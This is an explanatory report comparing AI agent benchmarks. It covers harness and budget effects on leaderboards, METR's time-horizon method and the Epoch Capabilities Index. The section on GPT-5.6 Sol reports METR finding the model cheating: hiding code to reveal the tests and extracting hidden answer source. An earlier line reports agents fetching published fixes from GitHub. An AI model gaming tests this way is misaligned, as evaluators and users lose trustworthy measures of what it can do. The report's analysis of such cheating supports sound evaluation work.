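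Their runs had no web access because DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published repair from GitHub in 71% of early runs with web access. Agents in Agents' Last Exam can search the web, and the code for its public tasks is also on GitHub. There is no evidence that agents have found answers there.

### The November table in whole tasks

On 23 November 2026, the v1.1 leaderboard covered 122 public tasks. Four of its first rows, and two lower ones that help with the comparison, look like this:

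| Model and effort | Harness | Tasks passed, v1.1 | Pass rate, v1.1 | Pass rate, earlier set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | ALE-Claw | 56 | 45.9% | not listed |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro (max) | Kimi Code | 53 | 43.4% | not listed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Claude Code | 53 | 43.4% | 38.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (effort not stated) | Codex | 52 | 42.6% | 34.2% |
| Kimi K3 (max) | Kimi Code | 43 | 35.2% | 28.3% |
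| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Codex | 37 | 30.3% | 30.6% (effort not stated) |

The first and fourth rows differ by four tasks, the same gap as between first and last place at the Remote Labor Index's launch, and this gap could also be luck. When two agents score this close together, each will usually succeed on some tasks that the other fails. If their results differed on 20 tasks, one agent would have to win 15 of them, a lead of 10, to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance. The first eight rows of the full leaderboard are within nine tasks of each other.

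The models also ran in different harnesses. Carbon used the benchmark team's own, and the other three used their developers' products. Carbon might have scored differently in Gemini CLI, and so might Claude in ALE-Claw. Only one model on the leaderboard, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, ran in two harnesses, and it passed 36 tasks in both Codex and Claude Code. This suggests the harness mattered little for MiniMax, but it is weak evidence about models that ran in their own developers' harnesses.

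Two days later, the archived page's list of other benchmarks showed three newer agents ahead of Carbon on v1.1: GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7%. The first and last figures match 58 and 57 tasks out of 122, but no whole number of tasks gives 46.9%, so Fable 5.2's figure may come from several runs or fewer tasks.

Rotating the tasks can change a developer's apparent progress even when its model stays the same. The earlier set's percentages fit a total of 152 tasks, though the archived page gives 147. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58 of the 152 and GPT-6 Astra passed 52, but that six-task lead shrank to one task on v1.1, even though neither model had been replaced and both were still in the same harness. From the earlier set to v1.1, Astra's pass rate rose by 8.4 points, Opus 5.5's by 5.2 and Kimi K3's by 6.9, while GPT-5.6 Sol's barely changed. Sol ranked just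 above Kimi K3 on the earlier set and well below it on v1.1. No single adjustment would convert old scores into new ones, so a developer's progress has to be measured on one set at a time.

Changing the reasoning effort setting can outweigh all of these differences. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 30.3% of the earlier tasks but only 7 of 122 (5.7%) on v1.1, this time with reasoning effort turned off. A reader who looked only at the model and harness columns would attribute the drop to the new tasks.

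### Harness effects on other tests

Several other tests compare one model in different harnesses. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) covers long multilingual workflows, *SpatialBench* (2025) covers the analysis of biological data, and *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) covers software repair. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on a puzzle test in which an agent has to discover the goal by exploring. The model is the same within each row below.

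| Test | Model | Lowest and highest scores | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PolyWorkBench* | GLM-5.1 | 78.1% in Codex, 79.0% in Hermes | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (Liu and Han) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent, 95.1% in Claude Code | 2.0 |
| *PolyWorkBench* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.8% in Codex, 92.3% in Claude Code | 22.5 |
| *SpatialBench* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.4% in a basic harness, 61.7% in the Latch agent | 23.3 |
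| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | Qwen 3.6-flash | Lowest and highest of seven harnesses | 24.3 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize) | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% in the Standard harness, 99.9% in the Provider Adapter | 37.2 |

Some large gaps come from a poor connection between the harness and the test. Liu and Han cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. In Liu and Han's own runs, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model. Some of that model's responses had hit the limit on output length, and OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue. A fault like this is easy to fix once noticed, and fixing it may close the gap.

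The ARC-AGI-3 result has a different cause. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. Losing that reasoning is a serious handicap in a game where each move depends on what the player has already worked out. The difference in effort settings is unlikely to explain the gap, because the lower-scoring run used the higher setting ("max", compared with "high") and cost more ($26,000, compared with $19,000). Scores on a short spreadsheet task would probably differ much less between the two harnesses, because the file preserves most of the work.

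Harnesses made for a particular field can also raise scores. On SpatialBench, Opus 4.5 scored 13.6 points higher in the specialised Latch agent than in Claude Code. In Claude Code, it beat the smaller Claude Sonnet model by only 3 points, so a biology laboratory would have gained more from the better harness than from the better model.

A model can also work better in one harness than another, perhaps because its developer trained it there. Thangarajah and colleagues, cited by Liu and Han, found that models fine-tuned on records of work in one harness lost as much as 29 points when run in another. This could explain why Claude Opus 4.8 did so much better in Claude Code than in Codex on PolyWorkBench. *ShellBench* (2026), which ran eleven models in five harnesses on everyday tasks, has similar results for models from other developers. In Claude Code, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 9.2 points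 below its average across the five harnesses, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points below its own average.

A developer's own harness isn't always the best for its models. On Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.7 did worse in Claude Code than in Cursor, ALE-Claw or OpenClaw, and GPT-5.4 did worst in Codex. How well a harness suits a model seems to depend on the tasks and the harness version as well as on who made the harness.

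A harness can also affect how long a model keeps working. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tested three models in four harnesses on 100 workplace tasks. Kimi K2.7's results depended most on the harness. It did best in OpenCode, while in Pi and Codex it used few tokens and scored only about 12. GPT-5.4 also used few tokens and scored low when run in Codex on Agents' Last Exam. The agents may have stopped too early, though neither result proves it. A good first check would be to look at how their runs ended.

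These explanations account for both the small and the large gaps. Switching between mature harnesses often makes little difference when they are properly connected, preserve what the model needs and have adequate tools, but one poorly fitting harness is enough to produce a wide range. The range therefore depends on which harnesses the researchers include, and the "up to 24 points" on Claw-SWE-Bench is the gap to the worst of seven. Harness developers can also widen the range by tuning on the test, which raises the top score. One entry in that comparison had improved itself using feedback from the same tasks on which it was later scored, and the paper warns that comparing it with the others is unequal.

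A model's strength doesn't reliably predict how much the harness will affect its score. On Claw-SWE-Bench, a harness called nanobot trailed the best one by 10.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash but by only 2.1 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the stronger model. On PolyWorkBench, however, the stronger model's score varied more. Opus 4.8's score differed by 22.5 points across harnesses, while GLM-5.1's hardly changed.

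Rankings sometimes stay the same when the harness changes. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 AI research tasks in Claude Code, in each developer's own harness and in OpenCode. The models ranked in the same order each time. Each agent had three attempts per task, and the harness affected the average score more than the best score. Kimi's average was 0.055 higher in its own harness than in Claude Code, while no model's best-of-three score changed by more than 0.035. A test that counts only the best attempt can therefore hide differences in reliability that a user would notice.

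On PolyWorkBench, the ranking does change with the harness. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GLM-5.1 by 13.8 points when both ran in Claude Code, but lost by 8.3 points when both ran in Codex. Running every model in the same harness therefore doesn't guarantee a fair ranking.

### Three ways to choose the harness

An evaluator can put every model in one common harness, run each in its developer's own product, or report the best result anyone has found for each model. Agents' Last Exam shows how much this choice can matter, because it tested three leading models of early 2026 in enough harnesses to apply all three protocols.

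| Protocol | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common harness (OpenClaw) | 21.1% | 15.1% | 14.1% |
| Developer's own (Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI) | 24.0% | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Best result found | 24.0% (Codex) | 20.4% (Cursor) | 15.8% (Gemini CLI) |

GPT-5.5 always comes first, but its lead over Opus 4.7 is 6.0, 10.8 or 3.6 points, depending on the harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro moves from third place to second, ahead of Opus, when each model runs in its developer's own product. That gap is only about four tasks and could be due to chance, but a ranking would still show the change in order.

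A common harness, such as Stirrup in GDPval-AA, is the best choice for attributing a difference in scores to the models. Outsiders can repeat the test, and a new model needs only one run. Evaluators also need shared software to launch the agents and collect the results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project by researchers at Princeton and elsewhere, provides software that runs agents in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours. It is also meant to remove common bugs that distort scores.

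The main problem with a common harness is that it can favor one model and handicap another, as Claude Code and Codex did on PolyWorkBench. Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing the harness first. *ShellBench* measured how far each model's score in a harness differed from that model's average over all five harnesses. The standard deviation was 1.4 points for OpenClaw and 4.7 for Claude Code. Scores in OpenClaw therefore mostly followed the overall quality of the models, which made it the more neutral choice for that suite. This test requires running several models in several harnesses, which is much of the expense a common harness was supposed to avoid, but it doesn't have to be repeated for every new model.

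Testing each model in its developer's own harness makes the most sense for a buyer. Customers will mostly use Claude in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex, and developers have a strong incentive to connect their models properly. The Remote Labor Index took roughly this approach when it moved to those two products. The protocol fails when readers attribute the product's performance to the model alone. A good model in a poor harness scores lower than it should, and if a developer has no harness, the tester has to borrow one, as happened with MiniMax. Harnesses also change without notice. Liu and Han cite a finding by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, so two models tested a month apart have probably run in different software. The effect on scores may be small, though, since Ben Sghaier and colleagues found no significant gain across 35 consecutive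 releases of one harness with a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled.

Reporting a model's best result across harnesses makes sense for someone who needs to know what the model could do when used skillfully, for example to plan for misuse. A poorly suited harness then doesn't lower the reported score, as long as someone has tried a better one. Reporting a weaker result would put Opus 4.7 at 13% or 15% on Agents' Last Exam, although it has scored above 20%.

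Comparing models by their best harness score can favor those tested in more harnesses. Agents' Last Exam tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in five harnesses each but Gemini 3.1 Pro in only two, so Gemini had fewer chances of a good fit or a lucky run. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five will be about 2.3 points above the average by luck alone, and the best of two about 1.1. Rerunning the winning combination and reporting only the new score removes the advantage from luck, but doesn't help a model whose best harness wasn't tested.

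The most useful addition to the v1.1 leaderboard would be a second run of each leading model in ALE-Claw, where Gemini 4 Carbon already has a score. Running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the earlier 152 tasks cost $2,440 in total, so running both on the current 122 would probably cost about $2,000. Rerunning each existing entry would also show whether a three-task lead persists.

### Equal tokens, equal dollars or equal time

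Every one of these protocols needs a rule about budgets, and "the same budget for everyone" has at least three meanings. On the earlier task set, the two leading agents used these amounts:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 4.2 billion | 581 million | 7.2 |
| Output tokens | 25.9 million | 6.3 million | 4.1 |
| Estimated cost | $1,340 | $1,100 | 1.2 |
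| Running time | 183 hours | 146 hours | 1.2 |

Limiting Claude to the number of tokens Astra used would have stopped it long before it finished, while limiting it to Astra's cost or time would have made much less difference. Anyone who wanted Claude to look worse could therefore limit tokens and still claim that the budgets were equal.

Giving each model the same number of tokens appeals to researchers because prices and server speeds don't affect the limit. But developers divide text into tokens differently, so the same document can take more tokens with one model than with another. Input tokens also depend heavily on the harness, which may resend its instructions, its list of tools and the conversation so far at every step. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models and three to four times as much with another. In a comparison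 of harnesses, a token limit therefore partly tests how efficiently each one manages the conversation.

Giving each model the same dollar budget is the natural rule for a buyer, and it favours cheap models. GPT-6 Luna passed 25.0% of the earlier tasks for a total of $21. Opus 5.5's budget would have paid for more than 60 attempts by Luna at every task. However, extra attempts help little unless the user or the agent can tell which one is right without seeing the hidden reference. Prices also change for commercial reasons, so a model could do better on an equal-dollar test just because its developer halved the price.

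Comparing models over equal time matters to a client with a deadline, and it can change which model scores higher. On v1.1, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 53 tasks, but Kimi took 61 hours in total and Claude took 177. The difference depends partly on the developers' servers, which could be slower in a busy week. Some of the time is also spent waiting for a simulation or a render to finish, which no model can speed up.

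A limit that few runs reach avoids most of these problems. In the paper's main experiments, 3.8% of runs hit the five-hour limit, from 0.3% in OpenHands to 5.7% in OpenClaw. The grader still scored whatever files those runs had produced. Runs that hit the limit averaged 20.7, compared with 33.2 for the others. More time might not have closed that gap, because runs on the hardest tasks reached the limit most often.

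An evaluator that sets a generous limit should publish what each agent used, so that readers can apply their own budget. The archived leaderboard lists cost, time, input tokens and output tokens. It shows that GPT-6 Sol passed only three fewer tasks than GPT-6 Astra for less than a third of the cost. The v1.1 leaderboard lists only running time and output tokens, so it doesn't show how much Gemini 4 Carbon cost to run compared with Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, which each passed three fewer tasks.

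## METR's time horizons: one measure across successive releases

When Agents' Last Exam rotated its tasks, old and new pass rates stopped being comparable, even for the same model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tries to avoid this problem by reporting the length of task a model can complete instead of the share of tasks it passes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the time horizon. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes, so in principle models from 2019 and 2026 can be compared on one scale.

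The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model spends working. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people.

### From human working times to a horizon

The current version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

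METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates its length. Because the professionals are new to the project, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a 2-hour task as 2 hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the code.

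METR then runs the model several times on every task, and each run either passes or fails. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports about eight runs per task, while METR's more recent description reports six. METR chooses a harness for each model using a separate set of practice tasks, and has studied how much that choice affects the horizon.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success, P, to the human time, t:

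P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log h − log t)))

The fit produces two numbers for each model. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which P is 50%, and the slope, b, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of runs on 30-minute tasks and 20% of runs on 8-hour tasks. The halfway point on a logarithmic scale is 2 hours, which is four times 30 minutes and a quarter of 8 hours. The curve through both points has h = 120 minutes and b = 1. For the 30-minute tasks, log 120 − log 30 = log 4, so the curve gives P = 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 80%, as required. The same curve predicts a 67% success rate on a one-hour task.

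METR chooses the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so 16 versions of one problem count as much as 4 unrelated tasks. To calculate the 95% intervals, METR randomly resamples the families, tasks and runs many times and refits the curve each time.

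### From minutes to hours

In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1 with new estimates for 14 models. These six show the range:

| Model | Developer | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
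| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 101 minutes | 58 to 170 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The Decoder reports a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May.

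The value for Opus 4.6 isn't quite comparable with those in the January table, because METR (2026) corrected an error in its calculation in March. The old calculation included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which gives a longer horizon. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. If it cut Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, that horizon would be 256 minutes, and Opus 4.6's would be 2.8 times as long instead of 2.2.

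Changing some of the tasks had a larger effect. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, partly because some tasks were confusing or easy to exploit. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while Opus 4.5's rose only from 289 to 320. Opus 4.5's horizon had been 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's and was now 1.5 times as long, although neither model had changed. The comparison therefore still depends on the choice of tasks, even though the results are expressed in hours.

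### Three doubling times from one chart

METR summarizes progress as the time it takes the best models' horizon to double. This doubling time depends heavily on where the trend line starts. The last column shows how much the horizon would grow in a year at the rate in the second column.

| Models released since | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Doubling time, original suite | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
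| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 165 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 109 days | 17 times |

The figure since 2019 combines both versions, because METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks.

Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, the 196-day doubling time gives a horizon of 19 hours a year later, and the 89-day doubling time gives 92 hours. Readers therefore need to know the starting year behind a doubling time to interpret it.

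The shorter doubling times may mean that progress sped up around 2024. But the 2024 window has the fewest models, and METR gives no interval for it. The interval for the window since 2023 is 107 to 161 days.

Another possible reason is that doublings aren't all equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the rapid growth in that period may be due to how little difficulty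 rises across these tasks.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of those times, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons moved much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every task length also doubles every model's horizon, so the growth rate doesn't change. Likewise, when two models are compared on the same tasks, a shared error cancels out of the ratio of their horizons. An error that affects only the long tasks doesn't cancel out, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one likely cause, that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks.

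### The field's trend and one developer's

METR's trend line runs through the models that were the best available at release, regardless of developer. OpenAI and Anthropic alternated in the lead during 2025, but the line would have looked about the same if one had stopped releasing models and the other had kept setting records at the same overall pace. A developer can also improve without affecting the line, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, which had a shorter horizon than o3.

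From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon of Anthropic's models grew 5.3 times in nine months, which is a doubling time of about 113 days. However, both horizon estimates have wide intervals. If their errors were independent, the doubling time could be anywhere from about 70 to 260 days, a range that includes all three of METR's figures for the field. The true range is probably narrower because both models attempted the same tasks, but two releases still aren't enough to tell whether Anthropic was moving faster or slower than its rivals.

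The record of each developer's releases also has gaps. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had horizons on the original suite, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. In January it gave no new value for xAI's Grok 4, which had a horizon of 109 minutes on the original suite. In May 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 on its page as models without a horizon, and explained that it doesn't have the capacity to evaluate every release.

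The same table is weak evidence about which of two strong models is better. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 1.5 times GPT-5's, but their intervals overlap from 170 to 480 minutes. Intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so it helps to calculate an interval for the ratio. If we do this on a logarithmic scale and again assume independent errors, Opus 4.5's horizon could be anywhere from about half as long as GPT-5's to four times as long.

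Pairing the models' results task by task would make the comparison more precise. The published intervals don't allow this because METR resamples the tasks separately for each model, but an outsider could do the pairing with the data METR publishes.

The horizons of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, by contrast, differ by a factor of 91, and their intervals are far apart. The table is therefore good evidence of rapid progress since 2023, but it does not reliably show which developer was ahead in late 2025.

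### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them, and in its February progress report METR (2026) described the suite as "nearly saturated". According to The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable. No task takes longer than 30 hours.

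Saturation squeezes the top models together on a percentage scale but spreads them apart on METR's, because a few extra passes on the longest tasks can add hundreds of hours to a model's time horizon. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a slope b of about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a 16-hour horizon would pass 41% of 30-hour tasks and a model with a 270-hour horizon would pass 79%, a difference of about two passes on five such tasks.

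The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 4 of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, because overestimating a task's length can place it among the longest. Adjusting for this noise would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25% to 40%, though this range is very uncertain, according to the March analysis.

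ErnestScribbler's reanalysis had the opposite effect, raising the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR bases a task's length only on successful human attempts, whereas the reanalysis also accounts for people who gave up. The two corrections address different problems, and nobody has shown that they cancel out.

The shape of the curve also matters more near the ceiling. When METR experimentally changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. The real model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by making the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Other reasonable curves gave Opus 4.6 horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

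A handful of public tasks made a similar difference. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, or almost five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models the change is within 5% to 10%. The drop comes almost entirely from five machine-learning research problems in a set called RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. The drop is more likely a sign that a few tasks can strongly affect a horizon than a sign of contamination. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. The five tasks are optimization problems, and Opus 4.6 also does well on others of that kind.

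### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its usual harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code to reveal the tests METR was going to run. In another the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

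The horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing models.

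Each way of scoring cheats has a problem. If they count as failures, the estimate of 11.3 hours may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. This rule still makes sense for a buyer, who has no use for software that passes its tests without working. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, though it would be reasonable if the model had cheated on a random selection of tasks.

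The ranking also depends on which rule is used. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks just below Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview under the standard rule, but far above Opus 4.6 under either of the other two. Applying the standard rule to every model still doesn't make the comparison entirely fair, because METR can fail only the attempts where it detects cheating. It uses automated searches and human reviewers, but a model that cheats less openly would keep its passes and get a longer horizon. METR says cheating also depends on the prompt and the wording of the task, so a clearer prohibition might have changed the result.

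OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR published it. METR says the review was meant only to protect confidential information, and that it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response. METR takes no payment for evaluations, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains, although developers give it free access to their models.

### Half the time or four times in five

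Critics ask why METR uses a 50% success threshold, since an employee who failed half of their assignments wouldn't keep the job for long. METR replies that a higher threshold would be much harder to measure. A 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

METR does publish an 80% horizon, which comes from the same curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

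The model in the worked example, with h = 120 minutes and b = 1, has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, it would be 12 minutes. Real models have 80% horizons far below their 50% ones:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | Original suite |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | Original suite |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | About 70 minutes | Version 1.1, corrected |

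Opus 4.5's time horizon was more than twice GPT-5's at a 50% success rate, but the two were nearly equal at 80%. On this evidence, a firm that needed reliable work had little reason to prefer Opus 4.5. The GPT-5 figures come from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post about METR's evaluation, and the 80% figure for Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder.

METR points out that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. That similarity is useful for judging how fast the field is moving, but not for comparing two models that rank differently at 50% and 80%. In the March analysis, METR tried a version of the curve in which every model has the same slope, and it predicted results on unseen task families better than the standard version did. With a shared slope, the ratio between two models' horizons is the same at every reliability level, so the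 apparent difference in reliability between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be mostly noise in their slopes. Noise in the task lengths also tends to push the 80% horizon down and the 50% horizon up for the strongest models, so the true gap between the two horizons is probably smaller than the table suggests.

At the task length that matches its 50% horizon, a model can still pass some tasks every time and fail others every time. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks GPT-5 always passed could rely on it for those. Trying again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

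### Outside software

The tasks leave out most of the economy. They are also tidier than real software work, which often depends on colleagues, earlier decisions and goals that no program can check. METR agrees, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Their performance also dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR says an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work.

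METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less robust data to estimate time horizons for other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The method may not suit some work. The Center for AI Safety rejected it for freelance projects on which longer jobs were no harder for the models.

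OpenAI's internal data allow a rough comparison with real research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. Fitting METR's curve through the midpoints of the two ranges gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. These horizons are very uncertain because each fit uses only two points, and OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human hours. Still, 2 hours is far below the 12 hours that Opus 4.6 reached on METR's suite in the spring.

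The type of task mattered at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. These figures cover only OpenAI, so they can't show whose models are best at research.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He is right about the overstatement, and METR gives much the same warning. The case for a growing gap is weaker. The rough fit above implies that OpenAI's internal horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's rate since 2024 but faster than METR's rate since 2019. Naam's comparison also uses the 80% bar, which depends more on the uncertain slope than the 50% bar does.

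METR changed its tasks again on 20 November 2026. The title of the new report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) says that *AI R&amp;D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and "are getting harder to ...". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, says that the update adds much longer tasks, with estimated human times, and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. No program could have made that decision, so measuring this kind of work requires expert graders, whose expense and disagreements METR had avoided with automatic scoring.

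## The Epoch Capabilities Index: comparing developers when the tests keep changing

METR had to change its tasks as models improved, and most other evaluators face the same problem. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and researchers then move to harder ones. Few models have scores on both old and new tests, because developers withdraw old models, and a model from 2023 would score close to zero on many 2026 tests anyway.

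The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models on one scale even when they have been tested on different benchmarks. It combined 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and Epoch AI added seven the next month, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded that paper and employs two of its five authors. Epoch AI owns the index and publishes the code, so outsiders can check the calculation.

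### Linking tests through the models that took them

The index assumes that a model's score on a test depends on three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is the test's slope. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. METR fits a curve of the same shape but has to find out how long each task takes people, whereas Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the models' scores alone.

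The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points in capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty level, but it saturates sooner.

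In this invented example, model A from 2023 and model B from 2026 have never taken the same test. A third model, M, has taken both A's test and B's.

| | Old test (slope 0.1) | New test (slope 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | – |
| Model M | 80% | 20% |
| Model B | – | 50% |

Solving the formula for the distance between a model and a test gives

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / a

On the old test, A is 14 points below the test's difficulty level and M is 14 points above it, so M leads A by 28 points. On the new test, M is 7 points below the difficulty level and B matches it, so B leads M by 7 points. B is therefore about 35 points ahead of A. The formula also predicts the missing scores, 89% for B on the old test and 0.1% for A on the new one.

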